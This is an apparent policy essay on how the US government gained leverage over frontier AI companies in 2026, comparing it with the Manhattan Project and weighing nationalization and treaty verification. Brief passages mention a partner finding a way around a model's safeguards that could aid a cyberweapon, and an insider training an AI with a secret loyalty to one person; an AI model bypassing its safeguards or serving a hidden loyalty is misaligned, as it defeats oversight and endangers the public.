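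Anthropic agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that it knew its own product's weaknesses. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, such as collecting far more information about Americans than the user intended. It offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

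Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the military wanted either use Anthropic prohibited. In remarks quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, he said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the Pentagon did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military little in the near term. But the Pentagon's policy could change while a contract was still in force, and it did not want to need a company's permission to change it.

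Anthropic is more persuasive about reliability than about surveillance, because a manufacturer usually knows better than its customer when a product will fail. How much surveillance a democracy should permit is a political question, and an AI company has no special authority to answer it. But a standard of "all lawful uses" is only as good as the law, and Congress has not passed detailed rules for military AI. Rozenshtein argues that it should, and that clear rules would probably have prevented the dispute. Until it does, the limits will be set either by officials, who can change them at will, or by companies, which those officials can replace.

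### Thirty days and a letter

While the Pentagon and Anthropic were in court, the government began to intervene in the timing of AI model releases. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated explicitly that it imposed no licensing requirement.

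Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, the letter required it to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

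*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) explains how the Commerce Department could restrict access to an AI model by letter. Export controls cover technical information as well as goods, and showing controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. The department can require a single company to get an export license by sending it a letter, without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but no government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

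The legal basis was never made fully clear, and it is stronger for some parts of the order than for others:

- **The weights** fit the law best, since they are the technology itself. But someone who uses Claude over the internet never receives the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem.
- **Dangerous answers**, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technical information. The case for a total ban would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters could block them.
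- **Access to the running model** is the most doubtful, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software online. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law fell short.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone make a working cyberweapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic said the partner had found only a narrow weakness that exposed a few minor software flaws. The government already knew about these flaws, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Officials reportedly had no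 plans to restrict those models.

Both models returned on 1 July, after nineteen days. By then OpenAI faced milder pressure of the same kind. The government asked it to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and it complied without a letter, having just seen the effect a letter could have.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, calls the result licensing in practice, which is fairly accurate. A company may legally skip the voluntary review, but the Commerce Department could then have its model withdrawn the same evening it is released. Few companies would take that risk with a product that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

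AI companies would find an ordinary licensing system easier to work under. A utility that wants to run a reactor can read the safety rules, apply, and challenge a refusal. AI companies don't know what would make the government object to a model, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials treat companies equally, which was already a concern because Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon when its models went offline. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but with protections against political favoritism.

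### The landlord as informant

The trusted partner that alerted the government in the Fable case was reportedly Amazon, which rents computers to Anthropic, owns a large part of the company, sells its models and competes with it.

A cloud provider is a useful informant because it has skilled engineers and can closely observe the models it hosts, but its motives can be mixed. Amazon stood to lose money on its Anthropic shares if Fable stayed offline, but it also sells models of its own. Officials who rely on a provider's warning therefore need their own tests, especially when the developer disputes the danger.

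Cloud providers could also act as gatekeepers. Much of the government's use of Claude went through other companies' platforms, and those companies helped test new versions before the military used them. A government that wanted a model shut down could ask the cloud provider as well as the developer. The provider might agree more readily, since it would lose one customer while the developer could lose its business.

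Read literally, Hegseth's February order would have forced Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all do business with the military, to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon's own agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, less than 2 percent of what Anthropic earned in the second quarter of 2026 alone. But Anthropic rents nearly all its computers and could not survive long if the companies it rents from had to drop it. Lin's ruling currently bars the government from cutting Anthropic off this way, at least under the law Hegseth chose.

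Buying shares would be a gentler way to gain influence. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in awards it had promised but not yet paid. Intel announced that the stake would be passive, and that the government would have no board seat and would vote with the directors on most matters. A similar stake in Anthropic would make the government money if the company did well, but would not give it control of the board. It might also make officials slower to restrict the company, because doing so could reduce the value of the government's investment.

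### A request about codes

In early December 2026 the government tried to influence research that companies had not yet turned into products. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* summarizes a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

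On 5 December the companies responded with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The agency had good reason to worry, since codes protect bank payments and military messages, and replacing a broken one can take years. But a pause at two companies would not stop anyone else. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, published that month, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that discoveries are unlikely to stay inside one country or a few labs. She favored careful disclosure over slower research. Disclosure would protect the public better if other researchers are close behind, while a pause would make more sense if the two companies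 are far ahead and the replacement codes are not ready.

### What Washington can and cannot order

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 the government had much clearer powers over bomb materials than it now has over AI.

| Power over AI companies | Atomic counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | The War Production Board's AAA ratings | Very little |
| Compelled contracts | Groves's bargaining with DuPont | Stronger on paper, but untested on AI |
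| Allocation of compute | Wartime allotments of steel and copper | Barely used since the Korean War |
| Reports on training | Commission staff beside the managers at each plant | Officials rely on what the company tells them |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Replacing a contractor | The Commission kept the plant; Anthropic keeps the model |
| Export-control letter | Rules on restricted data and exports | Its reach over online use is doubtful |
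| Review before release | Reactor licenses after 1954 | Officially voluntary, with no public standard |
| Request to pause research | "Born secret" information | The companies can decline |

The government is strongest when it wants to stop something. It can refuse to buy a model, and it can get one withdrawn within hours, even on a disputed legal theory, because a company loses more by disobeying and then suing than by complying. In the cryptography case it could only ask, and the companies did part of what it wanted. Under the 1946 Act, a comparable discovery about bomb materials would automatically have been secret.

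Washington also has good ways to obtain a model that already exists. It can buy access, have its orders filled before those of other customers, and perhaps force a company to drop some of its terms. Most AI companies want the government as a customer, so it will seldom need to force them. Once the Pentagon has a copy of an Anthropic model on its own systems, Anthropic cannot switch it off.

The Atomic Energy Commission owned its reactors, so it could change contractors and continue production. If the Pentagon falls out with an AI company, it can at best keep a copy of the company's current model, which will become outdated as the company's researchers develop the next one. The Pentagon has no clear legal power to order a new model built to its specifications.

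A president could not simply take over the company to get around this. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Congress could authorize the takeover of an AI company, but the researchers would still be free to leave. For now, the government's best protection is that several American companies can build frontier models and most of them want its business. When the government broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

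## Would a single government project make AI easier to control?

A single government project would make it easier for a president to control frontier AI, and harder for anyone else to check what the president did with it. The Pentagon would no longer depend on a company that might reject its terms, because the people training the next model would answer to the government. But some supporters want such a project to beat China, some to keep out spies, and others to take a dangerous technology away from a few rich owners. A project that served one of these aims could do badly at another.

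### Three cases for a government project

The best-known prediction of a government project is in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected the US government to be running a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, by 2027 or 2028. He thought a frightening demonstration, or the discovery of Chinese spies in American labs, would change minds in Washington as suddenly as Covid had in March 2020. He expected the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

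Aschenbrenner says a government project need not mean nationalization. The companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing does, or form a joint venture with the government and the cloud providers. He calls his main claim a prediction, but he argues that a government project is also the least bad choice. In his view, a start-up cannot defend itself against Chinese intelligence, and no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow if the situation changed every week.

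Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, but Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds the forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to tighten security, but there have instead been commercial deals and looser export controls.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first, but it does not propose transferring AI companies to the state. It recommends that Congress fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and that AI orders get a DX rating, the highest in the modern version of the wartime priority system.

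Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the Manhattan Project also consisted of contracts with industry. Companies did run the plants, but the government owned the plants and everything they made. The commission's evidence of a race is also thin in one respect, because its key findings put the United States ahead in AI models and describe "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" in China rather than a single AGI project.

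In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman starts from distrust of the owners, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He attacks a draft law, backed by Anthropic, under which regulators would block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman treats the threshold as permission to cause any smaller harm, but it reads more naturally as a rule about when the government should step in before a release, and companies would presumably still be liable for smaller harms. He is more persuasive when he says that outsiders cannot see into the companies, and so have to guess whether the companies' warnings of extinction are sincere or a sales pitch.

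In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman argues that the owners should get nothing, answering the many readers who thought he wanted to buy them out. He considers confiscation a question of sovereignty and suggests using the Defense Production Act. But that law does not turn companies into public property, and the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. Public ownership would probably require a new law, followed by either an enormous payment or a long court fight.

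| | Aschenbrenner's Project | The commission's program | Ackerman's public ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Win the race and protect secrets | Win the race | Put the technology under public control |
| Who would own the models? | Possibly a joint venture | The companies | The public |
| How would it start? | Defense contracts or an agreed merger | Contracts and priority ratings | Seizure without compensation |

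Other supporters of public ownership would not go as far. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, objects that a handful of billionaires are deciding the future with "virtually no democratic input". But owning half of a company's shares does not guarantee control, as Anthropic's voting rules show. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would wait to see how the companies fare. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they argue that both companies were founded to serve humanity and then gave in to market incentives.

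*The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (Jacobin, 2026) replies from the left that AI's purpose is to cheapen labor and concentrate power, and that a new owner would not change this. Public owners could choose other uses, but a government that relied on revenue from AI would have the same reason as a company to sell it to employers.

The three aims can also conflict. Secrecy almost caused a disaster at Oak Ridge, where workers had not been told enough to recognize that they were storing uranium solution in quantities that might start a chain reaction. The physicist Emilio Segrè noticed the danger on a visit from Los Alamos, and his colleague Richard Feynman went to Oak Ridge and insisted on explaining the physics to the staff.

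### Control without a takeover

Some AI policy researchers expect soft nationalization, in which state control grows while the companies stay private. The government might begin with reports and inspectors, then require approval for large training runs, and eventually put its own directors on company boards. It would use the mildest measures that met its security concerns, with full ownership as a last resort. Taking over Google or Microsoft would be very expensive, and their AI teams are hard to separate from the rest of the business. American officials also tend to believe that competition keeps the country ahead.

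Events in 2026 fit this forecast better than they fit Aschenbrenner's, since Washington gained a say over model releases without buying a company. But the forecast is so broad that almost any new rule would fit it. A buildup of controls over time would be better evidence, but some controls have not lasted. Anthropic's withdrawn models became available again, and a court blocked part of the government's action against the company. The same researchers expected Washington to avoid slowing American research, yet the National Security Agency has since asked two companies to pause their work on cryptography.

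Public stakes in AI companies were under discussion by June. David Sacks opposed the idea, while Trump hinted that he liked it (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs (Fortune, 2026). Earlier in the year, Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that nationalization did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory" (Futurism).

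Adam Thierer opposes both full government ownership and milder forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that companies find out which ideas work by trying them in the market, and that officials with a stake in the industry would start deciding which firms and technical approaches deserved support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

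The Manhattan District is a partial counterexample to Thierer's argument, because it paid for several ways of making bomb material at once instead of choosing one. But Groves knew what he was trying to build and had no customers to please, so the argument is stronger for commercial AI than for a weapons program. It will not persuade people who think AI is moving too fast, because they might welcome a state project for being slower.

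### Would one project end the race?

A single project would remove much of the pressure American companies put on one another. If OpenAI delays a model for more safety tests, Anthropic or Google can take its customers. The research organization Forethought accepts this in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), but expects the benefit to be smaller than it looks. Regulation could also slow a race between companies, and teams inside a single project could still compete. Competition between companies also has some benefits, since they look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

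American weapons laboratories did compete under a government monopoly. Edward Teller and his allies thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb, and in 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. The two laboratories competed for decades to design the country's warheads. But neither could take customers from the other, and the same government could overrule both.

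China's reaction is harder to predict. Pooling American chips might speed up the work and widen the United States' lead. Forethought points out that a wider lead could reduce racing, because the United States could pause later, when its models became dangerous, without falling behind. Aschenbrenner also wants the option of giving up some of the lead to work on safety. But a merger might bring more bureaucracy and fewer new ideas, and China might merge its own projects in response. A government that had justified the project to voters as a race would also find it awkward to stop.

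Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near having one, yet work at Los Alamos sped up instead of stopping. There was a fair argument for continuing, since the United States was still at war with Japan, but the project no longer had the purpose that had led many of its scientists to join.

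The success of the American bomb project started another race. Stalin created the First Main Directorate to run the Soviet bomb project two weeks after Hiroshima, and each revival of China's whole-nation system has followed a threat from abroad. An American government AI project would give anyone in Beijing who wanted a Chinese one a strong argument for it.

Supporters of a single project can reasonably reply that China might not be able to keep up. Its companies' combined AI spending would be smaller than Amazon's budget alone. Forethought lists weak Chinese access to compute as one reason its own doubts about a merger could be wrong. But a state can start to race before it has much chance of winning, as the Soviet Union did in 1945.

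Building AGI first would also leave the problem of controlling it unsolved. When Axios asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the United States had it than China and that the risks would need to be confronted along the way. His answer explains why he wants to win but offers no method for keeping the system under control. Gibbons criticizes the Manhattan Project framing and wants to give the government time to deal with AI's dangers. A project founded to go as fast as possible seems a poor way to gain that time.

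### Would it keep secrets better?

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is nearly enough to justify the project. He expects China to make stealing model weights a top priority and doubts that any private company could resist a determined effort by a major intelligence service. The government could vet researchers, watch them constantly, restrict their freedom to leave and guard the data centers.

A single project would have fewer security systems for spies to attack and could spend more on each one. Forethought accepts both advantages but notes that a single project would also be a more tempting target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. A very large project could have as many people and buildings to protect as the separate companies did. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America’s Superintelligence Project*, treat data centers, hardware suppliers, staff and cyberattacks as separate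 security problems, and merging the companies would not by itself solve any of them.

The wartime record on secrecy is mixed. The Army fenced in Los Alamos, read the residents' mail and gave leading scientists false names. Germany and Japan learned nothing that helped them, but the Soviet Union got the design of the plutonium bomb from people who worked there, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs, who had arrived with the British team, and Theodore Hall, who was hired at 18. Neither knew that the other was spying. Because the design work was concentrated at Los Alamos, one well-placed spy could learn most of it.

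More recent government secrets have also leaked. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published National Security Agency hacking tools. Within weeks of the most damaging release, criminals and foreign governments used the tools in attacks that shut down hospitals and shipping companies around the world. Stolen model weights could spread in much the same way.

The Soviet bomb project kept its secrets better than the American one, partly because it could exile the prisoners who had built its closed cities. An American AI project could not do that. It could watch its staff more closely than a company can, but some of the best researchers would not join if the restrictions became too harsh.

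The United States could also protect several companies by giving them intelligence support or by making strong security a condition of training the largest models. Forethought sees no reason in principle why this could not work, though it says its researchers are not security experts. No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025, but this is weak evidence that companies can protect them, since a good thief would leave no trace and a victim might keep quiet.

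A secret project would have one advantage over a well-guarded company. Because it would have no customers, competitors could not collect its model's answers and use them to distill the model. It would lose that protection when it opened its models to the public, and Aschenbrenner expects civilian versions after the most dangerous period has passed.

### Who could refuse?

A company can refuse the government, as Anthropic did when it rejected the Pentagon's terms, and its employees can protest or quit over the company's decisions. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone video. Some resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had quit Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", as Ackerman recounts. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, responded publicly that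 he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent.

Manhattan Project scientists had far less freedom to object. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos in December 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

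The most important objections came from Chicago, where the scientists had finished most of their work and had time to think about its consequences. James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, had joined on the condition that he could put his views to senior officials before anyone used the bomb. In June 1945 he chaired a committee of seven that wrote the Franck Report. The Franck Report argued against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many countries in a desert or on a barren island. It also warned that secrecy could not prevent an arms race, because Soviet scientists could retrace the American work within a few years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

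Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Days later, a panel of four leading physicists, including Oppenheimer, said they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Senior officials therefore considered a demonstration, but the people who had argued hardest for it took no part in the discussion.

Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had first urged Roosevelt to look into a bomb, tried to reach Truman. On 17 July, the day after the Trinity test, he completed a petition signed by 70 Chicago scientists. It asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard detailed surrender terms and refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. Szilard sent it through official channels to comply with the secrecy rules. Groves, who had once tried to have Szilard interned as an enemy alien, held the petition until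 1 August, and Truman never saw it.

During the war, the scientists could meet, write reports and collect signatures, but their managers controlled who read the reports and petitions. The public could not hear the argument until after the bombs were dropped. An opinion piece on Common Dreams goes further, arguing that wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent.

Scientists had more success after the bomb became public. In late 1945 they lobbied against a bill to give the armed forces a large role in atomic energy, and Congress chose a civilian commission instead. Dissent was still risky. Oppenheimer opposed a crash program for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and in 1954 the Commission revoked his security clearance. Its case rested partly on his Communist associations and false statements to security officers, but the charges also included his advice on the hydrogen bomb. Without a clearance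 he could not do government atomic work, whereas a researcher who falls out with one AI company can join another.

The record of private companies has its own weaknesses. Google employees won in 2018, but in February 2025 the company dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. That July, Google, OpenAI and xAI won Pentagon contracts on the same scale as Anthropic's, according to Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. A few executives made these decisions and can reverse them as easily. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The episode showed that employees can have considerable power and that the board had little control over a popular chief executive.

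Employees have this power because companies need them. Aschenbrenner expects AI to take over most of the work at AI companies, and if he is right, a walkout would matter much less. The same would be true in a government project, where dissenters would also have no other American project to join.

### Could Congress and the courts see inside?

Most members of Congress paid for the atomic bomb without knowing it, because the Army hid the money under vague headings in its budget. In 1943 Truman, then a senator, ran a committee that looked for waste in war spending, and his staff began asking about the huge site at Hanford. Secretary of War Stimson told him by telephone that it was part of a very important secret project, and Truman agreed to drop the inquiry. In 1944 the War Department finally briefed seven congressional leaders because it needed more money. Truman became vice president in January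 1945 but did not find out what Hanford was for until Roosevelt died in April.

Aschenbrenner does not want to repeat this. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's main officials, and he expects Congress to be involved because the project would cost so much. He is right about the cost. Data centers take a much larger share of the economy than the Manhattan District did, so nobody could hide a comparable program in the military budget. But members of Congress could approve the spending and still know little about what the models could do or who was using them.

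The law that created the Atomic Energy Commission also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, and required the Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee had its own expert staff and became one of the most powerful in Congress. It shows that a legislature can oversee secret work if the law gives it a right to information. Congress currently has no such right to information from AI companies.

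The committee was less useful to people outside it. It became a strong supporter of the program it was supposed to oversee, and most of what it learned stayed secret. In December 1949 operators at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air, apparently to test ways of detecting Soviet plants. People living downwind did not learn about it until 1986. In 1977 Congress abolished the Joint Committee and divided its work among other committees.

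Even so, the Soviet project had nothing comparable. No independent newspaper, court or legislature could challenge the ban on asking about the Directorate's work. After Beria's arrest in 1953, Malenkov, the head of the government, accused him of ordering preparations for the first hydrogen bomb test without telling the government. Malenkov was justifying Beria's removal, so the charge may be exaggerated, but he could still plausibly say he had not known.

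American courts have often deferred to the government's claims of secrecy. In 1948 a military aircraft crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained little or nothing about the equipment. A researcher who sued a secret AI project over safety could face the same obstacle.

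Judges and the public have seen more of Anthropic. Its lawsuit put official memos and emails into the public record, and its share sale obliged it to disclose its debts and voting rules. But the filings are meant for investors, who mainly need financial information, and are not designed to show what an unreleased model can do. Ackerman is right that most people cannot see inside the labs. A government project overseen by a strong committee might let a few elected members see more than Congress sees now, but let everyone else see less.

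### Who could seize power?

Supporters and opponents of a single project both worry that somebody could use superintelligence to overthrow the government, but they fear different people. Aschenbrenner thinks the head of a private lab might do it. He points out that the US military already has enough force to seize power but is restrained by the Constitution, the courts and a tradition of officers refusing illegal orders. The country does not give companies nuclear weapons to keep the government's in check.

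That is a good argument against leaving everything to a few founders. But he relies partly on people's ability to refuse as a safeguard, and he expects AI to replace most of the people in the labs. If AI also did much of the work of soldiers and officials, an illegal order might meet less resistance in the military and government too.

Forethought worries more about the single project itself. A president would have closer ties to one project than to several. Someone inside might also give the AI a secret loyalty, training it to serve one person while it appeared to serve everyone. Experts at rival companies with similar models could more easily expose this or other wrongdoing, but a single project would have no rivals. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so the public would have weaker tools than the government.

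The nuclear chain of command is a doubtful model for controlling AI. Gibbons notes that most Americans polled are uncomfortable with the president's sole power to order a nuclear launch. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to strike first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. Transferring control of AI from a chief executive to a president under similar rules would replace one powerful individual with another. The president would have the advantage of being elected, but would also command the military.

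Dividing AI development among several companies does not spread power very widely either, because few people control each one. If one company pulled far ahead, the others could do little to check it. To limit such a lead, Forethought suggests requiring the leading company to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Under another proposal, a central project would train and safety-test the basic model, and private companies would adapt it and compete to sell access.

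These designs need a government willing to enforce them, and the second also needs a government willing to limit itself. Forethought has not seen a plan that would reliably stop a central project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. Its best guess is that one project would be worse than several, though it stresses how uncertain this is. That guess depends partly on its researchers' estimate that the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10 percent. Someone who thought the risk much higher might accept more concentrated power if a merger would slow the race with China.

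## Can states limit a capability that companies hold?

States can limit what companies hold, and have done so in the chemical industry since 1997. A government that wants a treaty on AI therefore needs a law that binds its AI companies, but does not have to own them. Inspectors also need something to count. They could count chips, as nuclear inspectors could count plutonium, but chips are a much poorer guide to what a country can do.

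### What state monopoly did for nuclear agreements

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Each government owned all of its country's launchers, so neither had to persuade or compensate a company. Satellites could photograph the silos, so each side could check on the other without asking permission.

Inspectors can also count the material that goes into a bomb. Making plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes large plants, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must open their plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors take the amount of plutonium a plant held at the last check, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they find. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

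Accounting for nuclear material by measurement is inexact. A plant that separated 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 percent could lose 80 kilograms without anyone being sure it was gone. That is ten times the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency considers roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals.

This system never depended on state ownership. Private utilities own reactors in Japan, and inspectors visit them because Japan agreed to inspection of all the nuclear material on its territory. Under a 1987 treaty that abolished a class of missiles, Soviet inspectors lived in Utah to monitor the gates of a rocket-motor plant run by Hercules, a private company.

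State ownership also did not make governments trust each other. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic control to the United Nations. It drew on a report by American experts who doubted that inspectors could police plants belonging to rival governments. They wanted an international authority to own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. Baruch added punishments that no country could veto. Under his plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and settle the controls later. The plan failed because neither government would make the first concession.

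Some later agreements failed because governments cheated. Iraq ran a secret enrichment program in the 1980s while inspectors checked the sites it had declared. The Soviet Union signed a 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections, then expanded its weapons program, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organization. State control made it easier for the Soviet government to sign the treaty and also to cheat, because no independent company or newspaper could expose the violations.

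### How the chemical treaty reaches companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing, producing, possessing and using chemical weapons. Each member state must make these acts crimes for everyone on its territory and for its citizens abroad, so the ban also applies to companies, which are not parties to the treaty.

Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient in some inks and dyes, and it is also one step away from mustard gas. The treaty handles a company that makes it like this:

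1. If the plant makes more than a tonne in a year, the company declares it to its own government.
2. The government passes the declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague.
3. If the plant makes more than ten tonnes, the organization can send inspectors at 48 hours' notice.
4. The inspectors have up to four days to examine equipment and records and, if necessary, take samples.
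5. The organization must protect any trade secrets they see.

The treaty also deals with the problem that most dangerous chemicals have ordinary uses. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, in amounts that fit that purpose. A water company can therefore own chlorine, but an army cannot put it in shells. The fact that AI also has many ordinary uses does not by itself rule out a treaty.

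The United States had to pass its own law in 1998 to bring its companies into the inspection system. If a company refuses entry, officials need a warrant. The president can turn away inspectors on national security grounds, and samples cannot leave the country for testing. If China claimed the same exceptions in an AI treaty, the United States would probably call them loopholes.

By July 2023 the members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. The worst known violations have come from governments. International investigators found that Syria used sarin in 2017, four years after it joined, and Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. Syria and Russia denied responsibility. The members can update the rules as the technology changes, and in 2019 they added the family of poisons used in Salisbury to the treaty's lists.

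Chemical companies had good reasons to cooperate with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Few of them made money from weapons, and the treaty restricted trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out. The American industry's main trade association supported ratification. An AI company would have more to lose, because its customers are often paying for the same capability a treaty might limit.

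China already has part of a system for holding its companies to limits. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that more than 700 models had completed the Chinese internet regulator's filing process by the end of 2025. But that process would not cover a powerful model that a company used only in-house. The US government's pre-release review is officially voluntary, so an American promise to limit models would probably require a new law from Congress.

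### What could an inspector count?

Suppose several countries agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^26 operations, one of the thresholds in China's draft export controls. An inspector could estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's rated speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the running time in seconds. The table assumes chips rated at 10^15 operations a second that achieve 40 percent of that speed.

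| Chips in use | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 8 years |
| 10,000 | About 9½ months |
| 100,000 | About 29 days |

Inspectors could therefore ignore an isolated site with 1,000 of these chips and concentrate on large data centers, which are hard to hide because they need a lot of power and cooling. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could start with factory records and follow each chip to a declared building. They would need access to Chinese chip plants as well as TSMC's, and would have to find chips that smugglers had already moved.

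Finding out what the chips are being used for is harder, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution. The operator would save copies of the model's weights during training, and inspectors would choose some of them at random and rerun the training from each one to the next saved copy. If the results matched, the operator had probably described that part of the run honestly. But the inspectors would have to handle some of the company's most valuable secrets, and they could still miss a run on chips the operator had not declared.

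Better training methods would weaken the limit even if every company obeyed it. If new methods halved the computing needed for a given result each year, then after three years a run of 10^26 operations would produce a model that once needed 8 × 10^26. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). A treaty would have to lower its threshold regularly, which would give companies a reason to hide more efficient methods.

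Computers rented abroad create another gap. An inspector in China would not see a Chinese company's training run in Malaysia unless Malaysia had also joined the inspection system and required its data centers to identify their customers. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the advanced chips available in such data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States is trying to deny China compute, but an international inspection system would need much of the same information about who was renting it.

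Counting chips is least effective once a model is finished. A thief can copy the weights without removing the original, so an audit like the one for plutonium would find nothing missing. Open-weight models also spread by copying, but legally. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers a choice of models, in late 2024, and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. Nobody knows how many more people have downloaded the weights and run them privately, and a treaty could limit only future releases.

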